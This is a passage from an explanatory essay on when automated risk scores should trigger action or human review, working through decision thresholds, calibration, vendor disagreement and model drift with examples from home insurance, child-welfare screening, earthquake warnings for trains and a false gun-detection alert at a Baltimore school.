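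Fogliato and colleagues report another finding in favour of keeping people involved. After the tool arrived, staff investigated 62% of calls about Black children and 53% of other calls, the same nine-point gap as before. If the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen them only by the scores shown to staff, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. The gap between poorer neighbourhoods and others would have grown even more. Staff investigated 58% of calls from poorer neighbourhoods and 57% from others, while the scores alone would have produced 65% and 54%. Staff followed the tool to much the same degree for all groups, so the smaller gaps came from the other things they considered.

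### What the hotline's staff had

The hotline's staff had heard the call as well as seen the score, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, where the entries that the tool had read as zeros were still correct. The participants in the COMPAS experiments had only one paragraph about each defendant. Someone with no more information than the model can disagree with it only by weighing the same facts differently, and people tend to do that worse than formulas. An underwriter who has only the aerial photograph is in the same position.

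The tool may also have helped by showing only a number, without reasons. Fogliato and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have let the staff notice the zeros, but might equally have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records themselves.

If an insurer gives one underwriter an eight-hour day to approve 400 non-renewals, each file gets 72 seconds. Spending half an hour on each would take 200 hours, or a week for five people. An insurer that wants real review has to pay for those hours or send fewer notices, and a company that adopted the software to save on staff will be reluctant to do either.

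The call workers were also allowed to disagree if they spoke to a supervisor, and they did so in a third of flagged cases. Requiring a supervisor's signature makes each override harder, but the 1% goal that STAT reported at UnitedHealth would have penalised staff for overriding often, even when each override was well founded. An insurer could reverse the hotline's arrangement and require the extra signature when an underwriter agrees to end a policy.

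Many of the staff had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues don't know whether people who had worked with a score from their first day would have done as well. Elish cites research showing that pilots' manual skills fade when the autopilot does most of the flying. If the same happens to underwriters, an insurer's review could look successful for years while the experienced staff who made it work retire.

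The county could also see the results of some of the hotline's decisions. When staff screened in a call, a social worker visited the house and the county learned whether the family needed help. An agency can use those findings to check its judgement about false alarms and tell its staff what it learned. An insurer, by contrast, stops seeing a house's claims once it drops the policy, so an underwriter who has approved non-renewals for ten years may be no better at spotting the software's mistakes than in the first week.

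## How uncertain the scores are and where to set the threshold

An underwriter who gets no feedback on past decisions has to rely on the score, so the share of flagged houses that actually have the defect matters. That share depends on how rare the defect is as well as how good the model is.

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 homes and 2% of them, or 2,000, have a serious defect. Its model flags 90% of the defective homes and 5% of the sound ones, which comes to 1,800 defective homes and 4,900 sound ones. Of the 6,700 owners who might get a letter, 73% have a home with no serious defect.

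A vendor's test can look much better than this. If 20% of the homes in a trial had the defect, the same model would flag 18,000 bad homes and 4,000 sound ones, so only 18% of the flags would be wrong. An insurer that tests a model on a sample with a disproportionate number of damaged roofs, perhaps because it has claims files for those, will greatly underestimate the share of flags that will be wrong among its customers.

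### What each mistake costs

Acting on a flag that is probably wrong can still make sense. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because the bank loses much less by annoying a customer than by paying a thief.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for cancelling a policy. Call the probability of a serious defect *p*, the cost of cancelling a sound home's policy C_FP (for false positive), and the cost of missing a defect C_FN (for false negative). For now, correct decisions cost nothing. If the insurer cancels, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it keeps the policy, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Cancelling is cheaper when

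(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Say a missed defect costs the insurer $9,000 on average, and a wrongful cancellation costs it $3,000 in lost business and complaints. The threshold for cancelling is then a defect probability of $3,000 / ($3,000 + $9,000), or 25%. The 6,700 flagged homes have an average probability of 27%, just above the threshold. Cancelling all of them would cost $14.7 million in wrongful cancellations, and keeping all of them would cost $16.2 million in missed defects.

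The $3,000 leaves out the owner's losses, such as unneeded repairs or an uninsured fire. If those losses raise the average cost of a wrongful cancellation to $27,000, the threshold becomes 27,000 / 36,000, or 0.75, and cancelling the whole flagged group would cost $132.3 million. The insurer's decision about whose losses to count moves the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, even though the model and the houses stay the same.

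Elkan warns that every outcome has to be measured from the same starting point, and this matters once the owner's losses count. A justified cancellation then has a cost too, because the defect is still there and the owner has no insurance to pay for the damage. Elkan's full formula allows for this by subtracting the cost of the correct decision from the cost of each mistake:

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)]

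Here C_TN is the cost of correctly keeping a policy and C_TP is the cost of correctly cancelling one. If keeping the policy on a sound home costs nothing and a justified cancellation costs the owner $5,000, the threshold rises to 27,000 / 31,000, or 0.87. If a justified cancellation costs $9,000 or more, no score is high enough to justify cancelling. Cancelling would then shift the cost from the insurer to the owner, and would be worthwhile only if it led someone to repair the roof.

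Using one threshold for every customer is also a simplification. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a payment costs the bank $20 if the payment is legitimate and gains it $20 if it is fraudulent. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 4%. A home insurer has the same reason to use different thresholds for a cottage and a mansion, although the mansion's owner may also lose more from a mistake.

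According to its documentation, scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, sets the threshold for yes-or-no models at a probability of 0.5 unless someone changes it. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls that default "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". It is right only when false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Other thresholds are chosen by agreement among staff. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a test for deciding which bank jobs to automate, with a limit of 0.70 on each of four risks. Staff at Santander's AI lab chose the settings by consensus and checked how far the scores could move before the decisions changed. An insurer could run the same check on its own cutoffs.

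People will keep disagreeing about the $27,000. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) groups measures of a model's quality by whether such costs are known. Accuracy at one threshold suits a company that knows its costs. When the costs are uncertain, a measure like the Brier score is better because it reflects performance across many possible thresholds. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a defect, 0 for none). An insurer that can inspect only 500 houses a year has an easier problem, because it can rank the houses, inspect the top 500 and count how many have defects.

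### When to send the case to a person

Besides the two choices discussed so far, the insurer can refer a case to a person. Statisticians call this the reject option, and C. K. Chow worked out its theory for machines that read printed characters. The system refers a case when a mistake would be expected to cost the insurer more than a human review.

This example again uses the insurer's own costs of $9,000 and $3,000, and assumes a review costs $100. The reviewer in the last row below approves 20% of wrongful cancellations and rejects 20% of justified ones.

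| Action | Expected cost in dollars |
|---|---|
| Keep the policy | 9,000*p* |
| Cancel it | 3,000(1 − *p*) |
| Refer it to a reviewer who never errs | 100 |
| Refer it to a reviewer who errs in 20% of cases | 100 + 0.2 × 9,000*p* + 0.2 × 3,000(1 − *p*) = 700 + 1,200*p* |

With a perfect reviewer, referral is cheaper than keeping the policy when 100 < 9,000*p*, which means *p* is above about 0.01. It is cheaper than cancelling when 100 < 3,000(1 − *p*), which means *p* is below about 0.97. Nearly every case therefore goes to a person, even a house the insurer knows nothing about, since the average home has a 2% chance of a defect.

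The reviewer who errs in a fifth of cases is worth asking much less often. Referral now beats keeping the policy when

700 + 1,200*p* < 9,000*p*, so *p* > 700 / 7,800 ≈ 0.09

and beats cancelling when

700 + 1,200*p* < 3,000 − 3,000*p*, so *p* < 2,300 / 4,200 ≈ 0.55

Review still saves money inside that band. If this reviewer read all 6,700 flagged files, the total cost, including the reviewer's fees and mistakes, would be $6.85 million, less than half the cost of either cancelling or keeping them all.

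The band almost disappears if the reviewer resists false alarms no better than the hotline staff in Allegheny County did. A reviewer with roughly their record, who approved 57% of wrongful cancellations and 66% of justified ones, would be worth $100 only when *p* was between 0.24 and 0.27. Outside that range, the insurer would lose less by following the score, which fits the complaint that review often protects nobody.

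Counting the owner's losses moves the range for referral upwards. If a wrongful cancellation costs $27,000 and the reviewer errs in 20% of cases, referral makes sense when the probability of a serious defect is between about 0.44 and 0.92. Suppose the 31% for Tom Dahl's house is now the chance of a serious defect. His file would go to an underwriter if only the insurer's costs counted. Once his losses are included, the cheapest choice is to renew his policy without review, because a reviewer might cancel it by mistake.

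These calculations assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's. If both rely on the same photograph, the true band will be narrower.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula above needs a probability, but many commercial scores aren't probabilities. *Risk Is Not the Target* (2026), a paper on wildfire management, argues that some fire scores should be judged as scales of danger, where a higher number should go with a heavier load on the fire service. A score of 70 on such a scale doesn't mean a 70% chance of fire, so it can't be used in the formula even if the scale tracks that load well.

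Even when a score is a real probability, an insurer needs to know what period it covers. *Fire Danger in LA Is All Around* (Tartar, 2025) compares two companies' scores for homes in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. First Street rates a property's relative fire risk from 1 to 10, based on the risk accumulated over 30 years. CoreLogic's score, out of 100, is based on the projected cost of repairing or rebuilding after fire and smoke, and the company can calculate it for the present or a future date. A 1% chance of fire each year becomes about 26% over 30 years, so an insurer that cancels one-year policies at a threshold of 25% would cancel this one if it mistook the 30-year figure for the annual one.

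A score is well calibrated if, among homes given a 20% chance of being defective, about 20% are. To check this, the insurer can inspect 500 houses that scored about 0.40 and count the defective ones. If it finds 110, the true rate is 22%, and a rule that cancels policies above a score of 0.25 has been cancelling policies it should have kept. The inspections have to include houses whose policies the insurer would otherwise cancel.

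Some kinds of model are wrong in a predictable direction. Elkan describes a simple one, the naive Bayesian classifier, which tends to rank cases correctly but usually gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan suggests keeping the model unchanged and using past outcomes to find the score that corresponds to the desired probability. Good calibration isn't enough by itself. A model that gave all 100,000 homes a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the insurer choose which roofs to inspect.

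### One property, thirteen vendors

Insurers often buy their risk scores. According to the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner, insurers use wildfire scores from outside companies to decide whether to cover a home, what to charge and whether to renew. These decisions can therefore depend on which company's scores the insurer chose.

The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) sent the same 100 properties to 13 vendors of climate-risk estimates. GARP's *A Risk Professional's Guide to Physical Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that some vendors rated a property as highly exposed to flooding while others found no exposure. Eight vendors estimated how much damage each property would suffer in a once-in-200-years flood. The correlations between pairs of vendors' estimates ranged from 0.2, which is close to unrelated, to 0.9.

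Some of the problems came from the inputs. In a separate test with incomplete addresses, one vendor placed a well-known Boston store 1,507 kilometres away, on a similarly named road in Atlanta. GARP itself mistakenly left the minus sign off a longitude, which moved a Scottish property into the North Sea. Some vendors noticed and asked what to do. Others returned nothing, used the postal address instead, or supplied the hazards for that spot in the North Sea. An automatic rule could have acted on those hazards as if they applied to the property.

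Scores can also appear to disagree because vendors define their measures differently. For one property in Hong Kong, estimates of the number of days a year above 35°C ran from 0 to 192. The vendor that gave the zero meant that it considered the property not exposed to heat, not that the temperature would never reach 35°C. For wildfire, the vendors' measures differed so much that GARP gave up on comparing them. CarbonPlan, a climate research group, had the same difficulty comparing scores from the companies Jupiter and XDI. XDI scored the share of a property's value at risk, while Jupiter used measures such as the yearly probability of a fire.

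Steinberg (2026), in *Why Vendors Disagree*, found even less agreement among seven vendors. No two vendors named the same top two hazards for three test buildings. One reported a wildfire risk at a warehouse in an industrial part of Singapore with almost nothing to burn, probably because its model used only weather data. Steinberg also asked about flooding at 11 points on a toll road near Paris, and six vendors answered. Their agreement was 0.008 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

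That figure overstates how far apart the vendors were. Steinberg counted a point as flooded if the predicted depth was above zero, so forecasts of one millimetre and zero counted as a disagreement. A threshold, including an insurer's, can turn small differences between models into completely different decisions. All six vendors did agree about the most obvious danger spot, 28 metres from the Seine.

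Both studies covered projections years or decades ahead, mainly for banks and investors. A home insurer's estimate for the coming year should be easier to get right. But in an earlier comparison of two flood models for Los Angeles County, the models gave similar scores to only about one property in five, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

### What the Los Angeles fires showed about the scores

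The fires were a rare chance to compare risk scores with actual losses. About 95% of the homes destroyed in Altadena had scored at least 7 out of 10 with First Street, Tartar reports, and CoreLogic had rated most homes there at high or very high risk of wildfire damage. But in the Palisades Fire area, CoreLogic had given about 850 (15%) of the destroyed homes a score in the "moderate" range.

CoreLogic, now called Cotality, later analysed the fires using two of its products. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that 75% of the structures inside the perimeter of the Eaton Fire, which burned Altadena, had a low to moderate wildfire hazard but a high to very high hazard of conflagration, meaning fire that spreads from building to building. So the company's products had rated much the same neighbourhood at both ends of the scale, depending on whether they measured repair costs, the surrounding vegetation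 and terrain, or the closeness of the houses. Each rating may be correct for what it measures, but if an insurer stores only "wildfire: low" in the field its rule uses, the rule cannot take the other ratings into account.

Many models share this weakness. Headwaters Economics, a research group, found that wildfire models mainly describe how fire behaves in natural vegetation and don't yet fully capture its spread through neighbourhoods. The industry also has no agreed way to test the models. More than 80 specialists met in California in June 2026 after teams had submitted 28 models to a joint exercise, but the organisers chose not to compare the models with one another. The Fire Safety Research Institute's *Wildfire Risk Modeling Leaders Convene to Advance Fire Risk Intelligence* (2026) lists shared validation methods among the field's remaining needs and suggests starting with a definition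 of fire risk.

High scores for houses that burned are encouraging, but they don't establish calibration. Checking calibration requires counting every home with the same score, including the great majority that did not burn. One disaster can't show whether the scores are calibrated, since a house with a 1% risk sometimes burns. California's Public Wildfire Model Strategy Group (2025) warns that no model can forecast a particular fire.

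Estimating an insured loss also takes more steps than forecasting a fire or flood. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) follows a rainstorm through the depth of water at the building, the damage that depth causes, the cost of repair and the amount the policy pays. An accurate rain forecast can still lead to a poor loss estimate if a later step is wrong. If four steps each come out 20% too high, the final figure is about double the correct one.

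### When the world changes after training

A model can also start out well calibrated and become less so, which engineers call drift. Elkan gives a formula for one simple kind, in which the defect becomes more or less common but defective and sound houses otherwise look the same as before. It is easiest to use with odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

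Suppose the insurer trained its model when 4% of homes had the defect, and repairs have since cut that to 2%. The model gives a house a score of 0.40, or odds of 0.67. The base-rate odds have fallen from 0.0417 to 0.0204, a factor of 0.49, so the house's odds are now 0.67 × 0.49, or about 0.33, which is a probability of just under 0.25. The real probability is therefore a little below the insurer's threshold, even though the score is well above it.

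Real drift is usually messier. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison after release. Legally determining who has reoffended is slow, so the tool often lacks recent training data. Among people released in 2019, it missed 84% of those who returned within five years.

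Singh and Castillo trained new models on about ten times as many releases as the old tool had used. The new models missed only 17% of cases, partly because they flagged far more people. On the releases used for training, they wrongly flagged 26% of the people who stayed out of prison. On new data from 2019, that share rose to 43%, while the share of missed cases fell slightly. The models therefore overestimated the danger more on the new data, and anyone who had set a threshold from the training results would have wrongly flagged many more people than planned.

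### Equally good models, different answers

The same study measured how much a person's result depends on which model is used. Singh and Castillo built 78 models with nearly equal accuracy and similar error rates across groups, a collection researchers call a Rashomon set. Two models picked at random gave the same answer for 91% of people. But for about 30% of people, at least one of the 78 disagreed with the rest, mostly where the score was close to the threshold.

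That is less arbitrary than some earlier work suggested, and most people would have got the same result from any of the models. For the others, the result may depend on something meaningless. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients' diagnoses depended on a random seed, the number used to start a model's training. An insurer would find it hard to justify cancelling a customer's policy if a model trained with another seed would have led it to renew. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this problem.

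An insurer can measure the disagreement for each house. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists several ways to do it. One is the share of model pairs that disagree. If seven of ten models flag Ruth Pruitt's roof and three don't, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47%. Another is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities the models give for her roof. A third is to make small changes to the data about her house and check whether the answers change.

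The company then has to decide what to do when the models disagree. Singh and Castillo suggest using the lowest of the 78 scores, so that a person is flagged only if every model would flag them. Compared with a single model, this cut wrong flags from 43% to 28% of those who stayed out of prison, but raised missed cases from 17% to 31%. They base the policy on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and they accept that it reduces public safety.

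In the 2019 group, 29% of people returned to prison. At that rate, the unanimous rule avoids about 108 wrong flags per 1,000 people but adds about 41 missed cases, so it is worthwhile only if a missed case costs less than about 2.6 times as much as a wrong flag. In the insurance example above, a missed case costs the insurer 3 times as much as a wrong flag, so with the same error rates the insurer would reject the unanimous rule. If it also counted the owner's losses, the ratio would fall to one-third and it would adopt the rule.

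Two houses can both have an average score of 0.30, one because every model scores it at about 0.30 and the other because the models' scores range from 0.05 to 0.70. The expected-cost formula treats the two houses alike. But a phone call about the second house may settle whether its roof is old or new, so reviewing that house is a better use of a reviewer's time.

### What a prediction interval promises

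Some models give a range as well as a single figure, and conformal prediction is a popular way to produce one. In the simplest version, the insurer sets aside some past homes and measures how far the model's predictions for them were from the actual figures. If 80% of the errors were under $4,000, the range for each new home runs from $4,000 below the prediction to $4,000 above it, and should contain the actual figure about 80% of the time. The method works with any model and doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. But the new homes must come from the same population as those set aside, so if the population drifts, the ranges may no longer contain the actual figure as often as expected.

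The guarantee also applies only on average. An "80% interval" contains the true value for at least about 80% of homes overall, but the chance for a particular home can be higher or lower. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 homes are ordinary, and their intervals are right 85% of the time. The other 1,000 are unusual, perhaps very old or oddly built, and their intervals are right 35% of the time. The overall rate is exactly 80%, so the guarantee holds, but a cancellation rule is likely to pick out the unusual homes.

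Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, used the method to test advice to customers, such as "make this change and your premium will fall". They worked with 57,832 flood claims from Florida. For one policyholder, moving the insured contents to an upper floor lowered the model's predicted loss ratio from 0.46 to 0.31, but the 80% interval for the new prediction reached up to 0.56, so the improvement might not be real. In an artificial dataset of monitored drivers, between 0.2% and 3.8% of the recommendations from four methods passed an 80% test of reliability. An insurer that gives such advice without testing it this way could lead people to spend money on changes that don't reduce their risk.

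Fernandes Machado and Huang also show how weak the guarantee becomes for a selected group. If the method may be wrong for a share α of all cases, and the selected group makes up a share *s*, then the guaranteed success rate inside the group is only

1 − α / *s*

With α at 20% and a group that makes up half of all cases, the guarantee is 60%. The flagged homes in the first example make up 6.7% of the total, so the formula gives a negative number, which means there is no guarantee for them. Every flagged home's interval could be wrong and the guarantee for the whole portfolio would still hold. Versions of the method that widen the interval where data are thin do better in practice, but they don't guarantee correct intervals for each kind of house either.

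For a yes-or-no question, conformal methods return a set of answers, which may contain "defective", "sound" or both. When the set contains both, the method has not ruled out either answer, so an insurer could use that result to trigger a review, alongside the cost-based band.

### Checking the same house every month

With new images and cheaper computing, insurers are tempted to score a house more than once a year. ZestyAI's *Nearly $1 Trillion in California Homes Labeled "Low Risk"*, a press release from a company that sells property scores, describes wildfire ratings that use new satellite images every year. A company that regularly receives new images could run its rules monthly.

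Frequent checks find real damage sooner, but they also create more chances for false flags. If a model wrongly flags only 1% of sound homes each month, and its errors are independent from month to month, the chance that a sound home goes a year without a flag is 0.99¹², or 88.6%. The other 11.4% are flagged at least once, which among 98,000 sound homes is about 11,100 owners, compared with 980 after a single check. After five years, 45% of sound homes would have been flagged at least once.

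Errors are rarely independent. A solar panel that causes a false flag in March will probably cause another in April, so the share of owners wrongly flagged over a year may be nearer 1% than 11%, with the same few flagged repeatedly. Either rate is too high for a rule that cancels policies at the first flag.

Part of the problem comes from scores that move back and forth across the threshold. If Pruitt's score moves between 0.24 and 0.26, a surcharge with a threshold of 0.25 will keep switching on and off. Engineers solve the same problem in thermostats by using two thresholds. The surcharge might start at 0.30 and end only when the score falls below 0.20. This stops the switching, but if one bad photograph pushes Pruitt's score to 0.31 and it then returns to 0.24, she keeps paying. The surcharge therefore also needs an expiry date or a fresh check.

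The insurer can also wait for a second flag before it acts. If errors are independent from month to month, the chance that a sound home is flagged two months in a row at some point in the year is about 0.1%, compared with 11.4% for a single flag. Waiting delays action on dangerous houses by a month, which is tolerable when the problem is a worn roof but would not be in an emergency, such as when a train has to brake.

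A second flag is most useful when it comes from different evidence. Suppose the 6,700 flagged homes get a second test that is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, perhaps because an inspector looks from the ground. It confirms 1,620 of the 1,800 defective homes and only 245 of the 4,900 sound ones. The share of wrong flags drops from 73% to 13%, so the homes still flagged have an 87% chance of a defect, above even the 0.75 threshold. The insurer misses 180 more defects, which cost it $1.62 million, but avoids 4,655 wrongful cancellations, which would have cost it almost $14 million, not counting the owners' losses.

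If shadows in a photograph cause half of the first test's mistakes, and the second test uses the same photograph, it wrongly flags those 2,450 homes again. About 61% of the twice-flagged homes are then sound, yet each of these sound homes has two separate findings of a bad roof on file.

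## Emergencies, where waiting for a person has a price

When an earthquake is about to shake a railway, waiting for human review can do more harm than the false alarms it would prevent, because a bullet train at full speed covers almost 900 metres in ten seconds. An insurer assessing a roof, by contrast, can wait a month for a second photograph.

Adding the cost of delay to the earlier threshold calculation shows when waiting makes sense. As before, *p* is the probability that the danger is real, and C_FP is the cost of acting on a false alarm. The reviewer stops a fraction *k* of the false alarms, and the delay adds harm D if the danger is real. On average, review saves (1 − *p*) × *k* × C_FP and costs *p* × D, so it is worthwhile when

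(1 − *p*) × *k* × C_FP > *p* × D

Suppose a warning system gives an 80% chance that strong shaking will reach a railway. Unnecessary emergency stops cost $50,000 each, and a reviewer would prevent 90% of them. If strong shaking does reach the railway, the reviewer's delay adds $1,000,000 to the expected harm. On average, review then saves 0.2 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $9,000, and costs 0.8 × $1,000,000, or $800,000, so the train should brake at once. With these costs, it should do so even if the chance is only 5%, because review's expected savings equal its expected cost at about 4%.

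For the flagged homes, by contrast, review is worth a week's delay. Each has a 27% chance of a serious defect. A wrongful cancellation costs the insurer $3,000, and a reviewer stops 80% of them. A missed defect costs $9,000 over a year, or about $173 a week. On average, review therefore saves 0.73 × 0.8 × $3,000, or about $1,750 per home, while a week's delay costs 0.27 × $173, or about $47. The review could take about 37 weeks before the delay cost as much as the review saved.

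The test leaves out the reviewer's pay and the real dangers a reviewer wrongly dismisses. The earlier referral calculation included both, and review was still the better choice at 27%. For the train, including them strengthens the case for braking.

### How an earthquake stops a train

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, which rarely do damage, and slower S-waves, which do most of it. Sensors near the source pick up the P-waves and send their readings to a computer, which estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and predicts the shaking elsewhere. The warning travels much faster than the S-waves, so places some distance away can receive it before the strong shaking arrives.

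BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, gets earthquake warnings from ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington. BART's server calculates the expected intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale, which runs from I to XII, and signals trains to slow down if it is above IV. BART's earthquake drill notice, *October 16* (2025), gives the reduced speed as 27 mph, compared with a normal maximum of 70 mph.

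After BART's software slows the trains, people take over. Operators hold the trains in place or drive them slowly to the next station, staff inspect the track, and the control centre decides when normal service can resume.

An earthquake in Nevada in December 2024 shows how little time there is. ShakeAlert (2024) recorded a magnitude of 5.7, 63 kilometres east of Carson City, and sent its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began. S-waves travel roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they had already covered about 57 kilometres, leaving Carson City perhaps two seconds' warning. Towns further away had longer, but the warning was less useful because the shaking there was weaker. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, by USGS scientists and their co-authors (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019), concludes that human oversight of each alert is impossible.

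Japan's railways have gone furthest in cutting emergency response times. During the March 2011 earthquake, a seismograph on the Pacific coast detected strong shaking before it reached the bullet-train line inland. The system cut power to about 170 kilometres of track, and the trains' emergency brakes came on about three seconds later, according to the Government of Japan's *Lessons from Disasters*. The Mineta Transportation Institute, a research centre in California, reports that the system slowed trains from 171 mph to 43.5 mph. At the lower speed, a train has about 6% as much kinetic energy. No train carrying passengers derailed.

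Since then, the operator JR East has cut the average time between detecting an earthquake and braking from 3.9 seconds to 1.3. The news platform Nordot reports that this shortens the stopping distance at 320 km/h by about 230 metres. The company expected the change to cause about four emergency stops a year on top of the usual 20 or so. At the invented cost of $50,000 a stop, the extra stops would cost $200,000 a year. The faster system would pay for itself if it prevented $1,000,000 of harm once every five years.

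Placing sensors closer to an earthquake's source saves more time than faster software can. The Japan Times (2017) reported that a sensor on the Pacific seafloor would send the stop signal 10 to 30 seconds earlier on some lines. That might give a person time to glance at the data, but the railways use the extra seconds to brake the trains.

### Why a good warning system gives false alarms

Minson and colleagues asked how accurate warnings could be if a system knew an earthquake's final size and location the moment it began. Even this system would often be wrong about a particular building, because actual shaking typically differs from the forecast by a factor of about two.

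A simulation of ten million earthquakes across California tested alerts for a user who wants a warning whenever the ground will accelerate at more than 20% of gravity. The system sent an alert when it predicted shaking above that level. Among the earthquakes that caused an alert or shaking above that level, 25% of the outcomes were correct alerts, 63% were missed alerts and 12% were false alerts. Misses were common because weak earthquakes vastly outnumber strong ones, and a small fraction of the weak ones shake a building much harder than expected.

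The remedy is to send alerts at a lower level of expected shaking and accept more false ones. A literature review, *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning*, sets out a formula from Minson and colleagues for the share of losses that a warning system saves:

share saved = [1 − (*f* + 1) / *r*] / (*m* + 1)

Here *f* is the number of false alerts per correct alert, and *m* is the number of missed alerts per correct alert. The user's tolerance for false alerts, *r*, is in effect the cost of the damage divided by the cost of the precaution. The formula assumes that a precaution taken in time prevents all the damage.

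In the simulation, there are 0.48 false alerts (*f* = 12/25) and 2.52 misses (*m* = 63/25) for every correct alert. If damage costs 20 times as much as the precaution, the system saves 26% of the losses. If the user lowers the alert level until there are five false alerts for every correct one, but only one miss for every ten correct alerts, the share saved rises to 64%, even though most alerts are now false. But if damage costs only twice as much as the precaution, the same setting leaves the user worse off than having no warning. A railway and a surgeon in mid-operation may therefore need different alert levels from the same system.

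### The earthquake that didn't happen

On the morning of December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, but no earthquake had occurred. Phones buzzed as far away as San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025).

USGS published its preliminary findings the next month in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). The system had misread data from five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data centres, a fourth had broken down, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a town. The false warning went out through the government's emergency alerts for phones, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems.

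Three of the five stations had the same fault, so the agreement among the five was weaker evidence than it seemed. The system's safeguards should have rejected the bad data, and USGS is changing the software to recognise such signals. Two roof tests that use the same photograph have the same weakness, because a flaw in the photograph can affect both.

There was no time for a human check. The automatic record of the event, ShakeAlert (2025), predicted that strong waves would reach Carson City about 7 seconds after the message and Reno after about 12. Nobody could have compared readings from five stations in 7 seconds and still left people time to get under a table.

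The system's record also weighs against adding a reviewer. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* reports that the makers of MyShake counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and that a USGS official called this the first completely false one. Even a reviewer who caught every false alert would be worth adding only if one false alert did more than 170 times as much harm as delaying one real alert. That seems unlikely when the instruction is to drop and hold on. It could change if false alerts became so frequent that people started ignoring alerts.

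Thresholds can limit the effect of a false detection. ShakeAlert predicted only weak shaking at Sacramento, so a rule like BART's threshold of IV would have left trains further west running normally. In March 2026 the USGS's automatic system reported several more earthquakes that had not happened, with magnitudes between 3.2 and 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). All were below the magnitude of 4.5 at which MyShake warns its users, and no loud alarms sounded.

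### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Some emergencies leave a minute or two for a person to review an alert. The schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a program that searches images from about 7,000 cameras for guns. When it flags an object, trained safety staff look at the image and either cancel the alert or confirm it and notify the police.

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Omnilert flagged something that 16-year-old Taki Allen was holding outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and the reviewers cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

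Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that several officers pointed their guns at him, then handcuffed and searched him. They found an empty Doritos bag. Omnilert's spokesperson said the lighting and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. Allen said the police had shown him the picture, and he told The Banner that it looked like a bag of chips.

The reviewers had made the right decision in two minutes. But Omnilert's alerts also go directly to principals and other staff, any of whom can call for help. They receive cancellations too, so the principal either missed the cancellation or did not treat it as final. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) blames miscommunication among administrators. By the time the officers set out, the alert had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like a witness's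 account.

The *k* in the delay test therefore has to be the share of false alarms whose consequences a reviewer prevents, which can be much lower than the share the reviewer recognises. To work, a cancellation has to reach everyone who can act on the alert, including people who heard about it second-hand. The county could hold back the alert from principals until a reviewer confirms it, though this would lose a minute or two in a real attack. Or police dispatchers could check an alert's current status before sending anyone.

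The county chose training. Staff will get annual reminders of what the alerts mean, principals are to take concerns to the safety office, and police will remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. These steps should help, but they depend on a worried principal remembering the procedure in the evening. A few weeks later, police answered another Omnilert alert, at Parkville High School, and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

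The test doesn't clearly favour review here, because people can die in a two-minute delay if the gun is real. Suppose one alert in a hundred shows a real gun and reviewers prevent 90% of false alarms. Review is then worthwhile unless delaying the response to a real gun does about 89 times as much harm as sending armed police to an innocent student. People will disagree about that number but may not need to settle it. Staff could lock the school's doors at once, which does little harm if the alert is false, and call the police after someone has checked the picture.

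### Software that cuts off a suspected intruder

Security teams face a similar choice when software detects a possible attack on a computer network. They can let the software isolate the suspicious account or machine immediately, or wait for an analyst. Canale (2026) compared the two approaches in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using a simulated company network with 73 attacks over two days.

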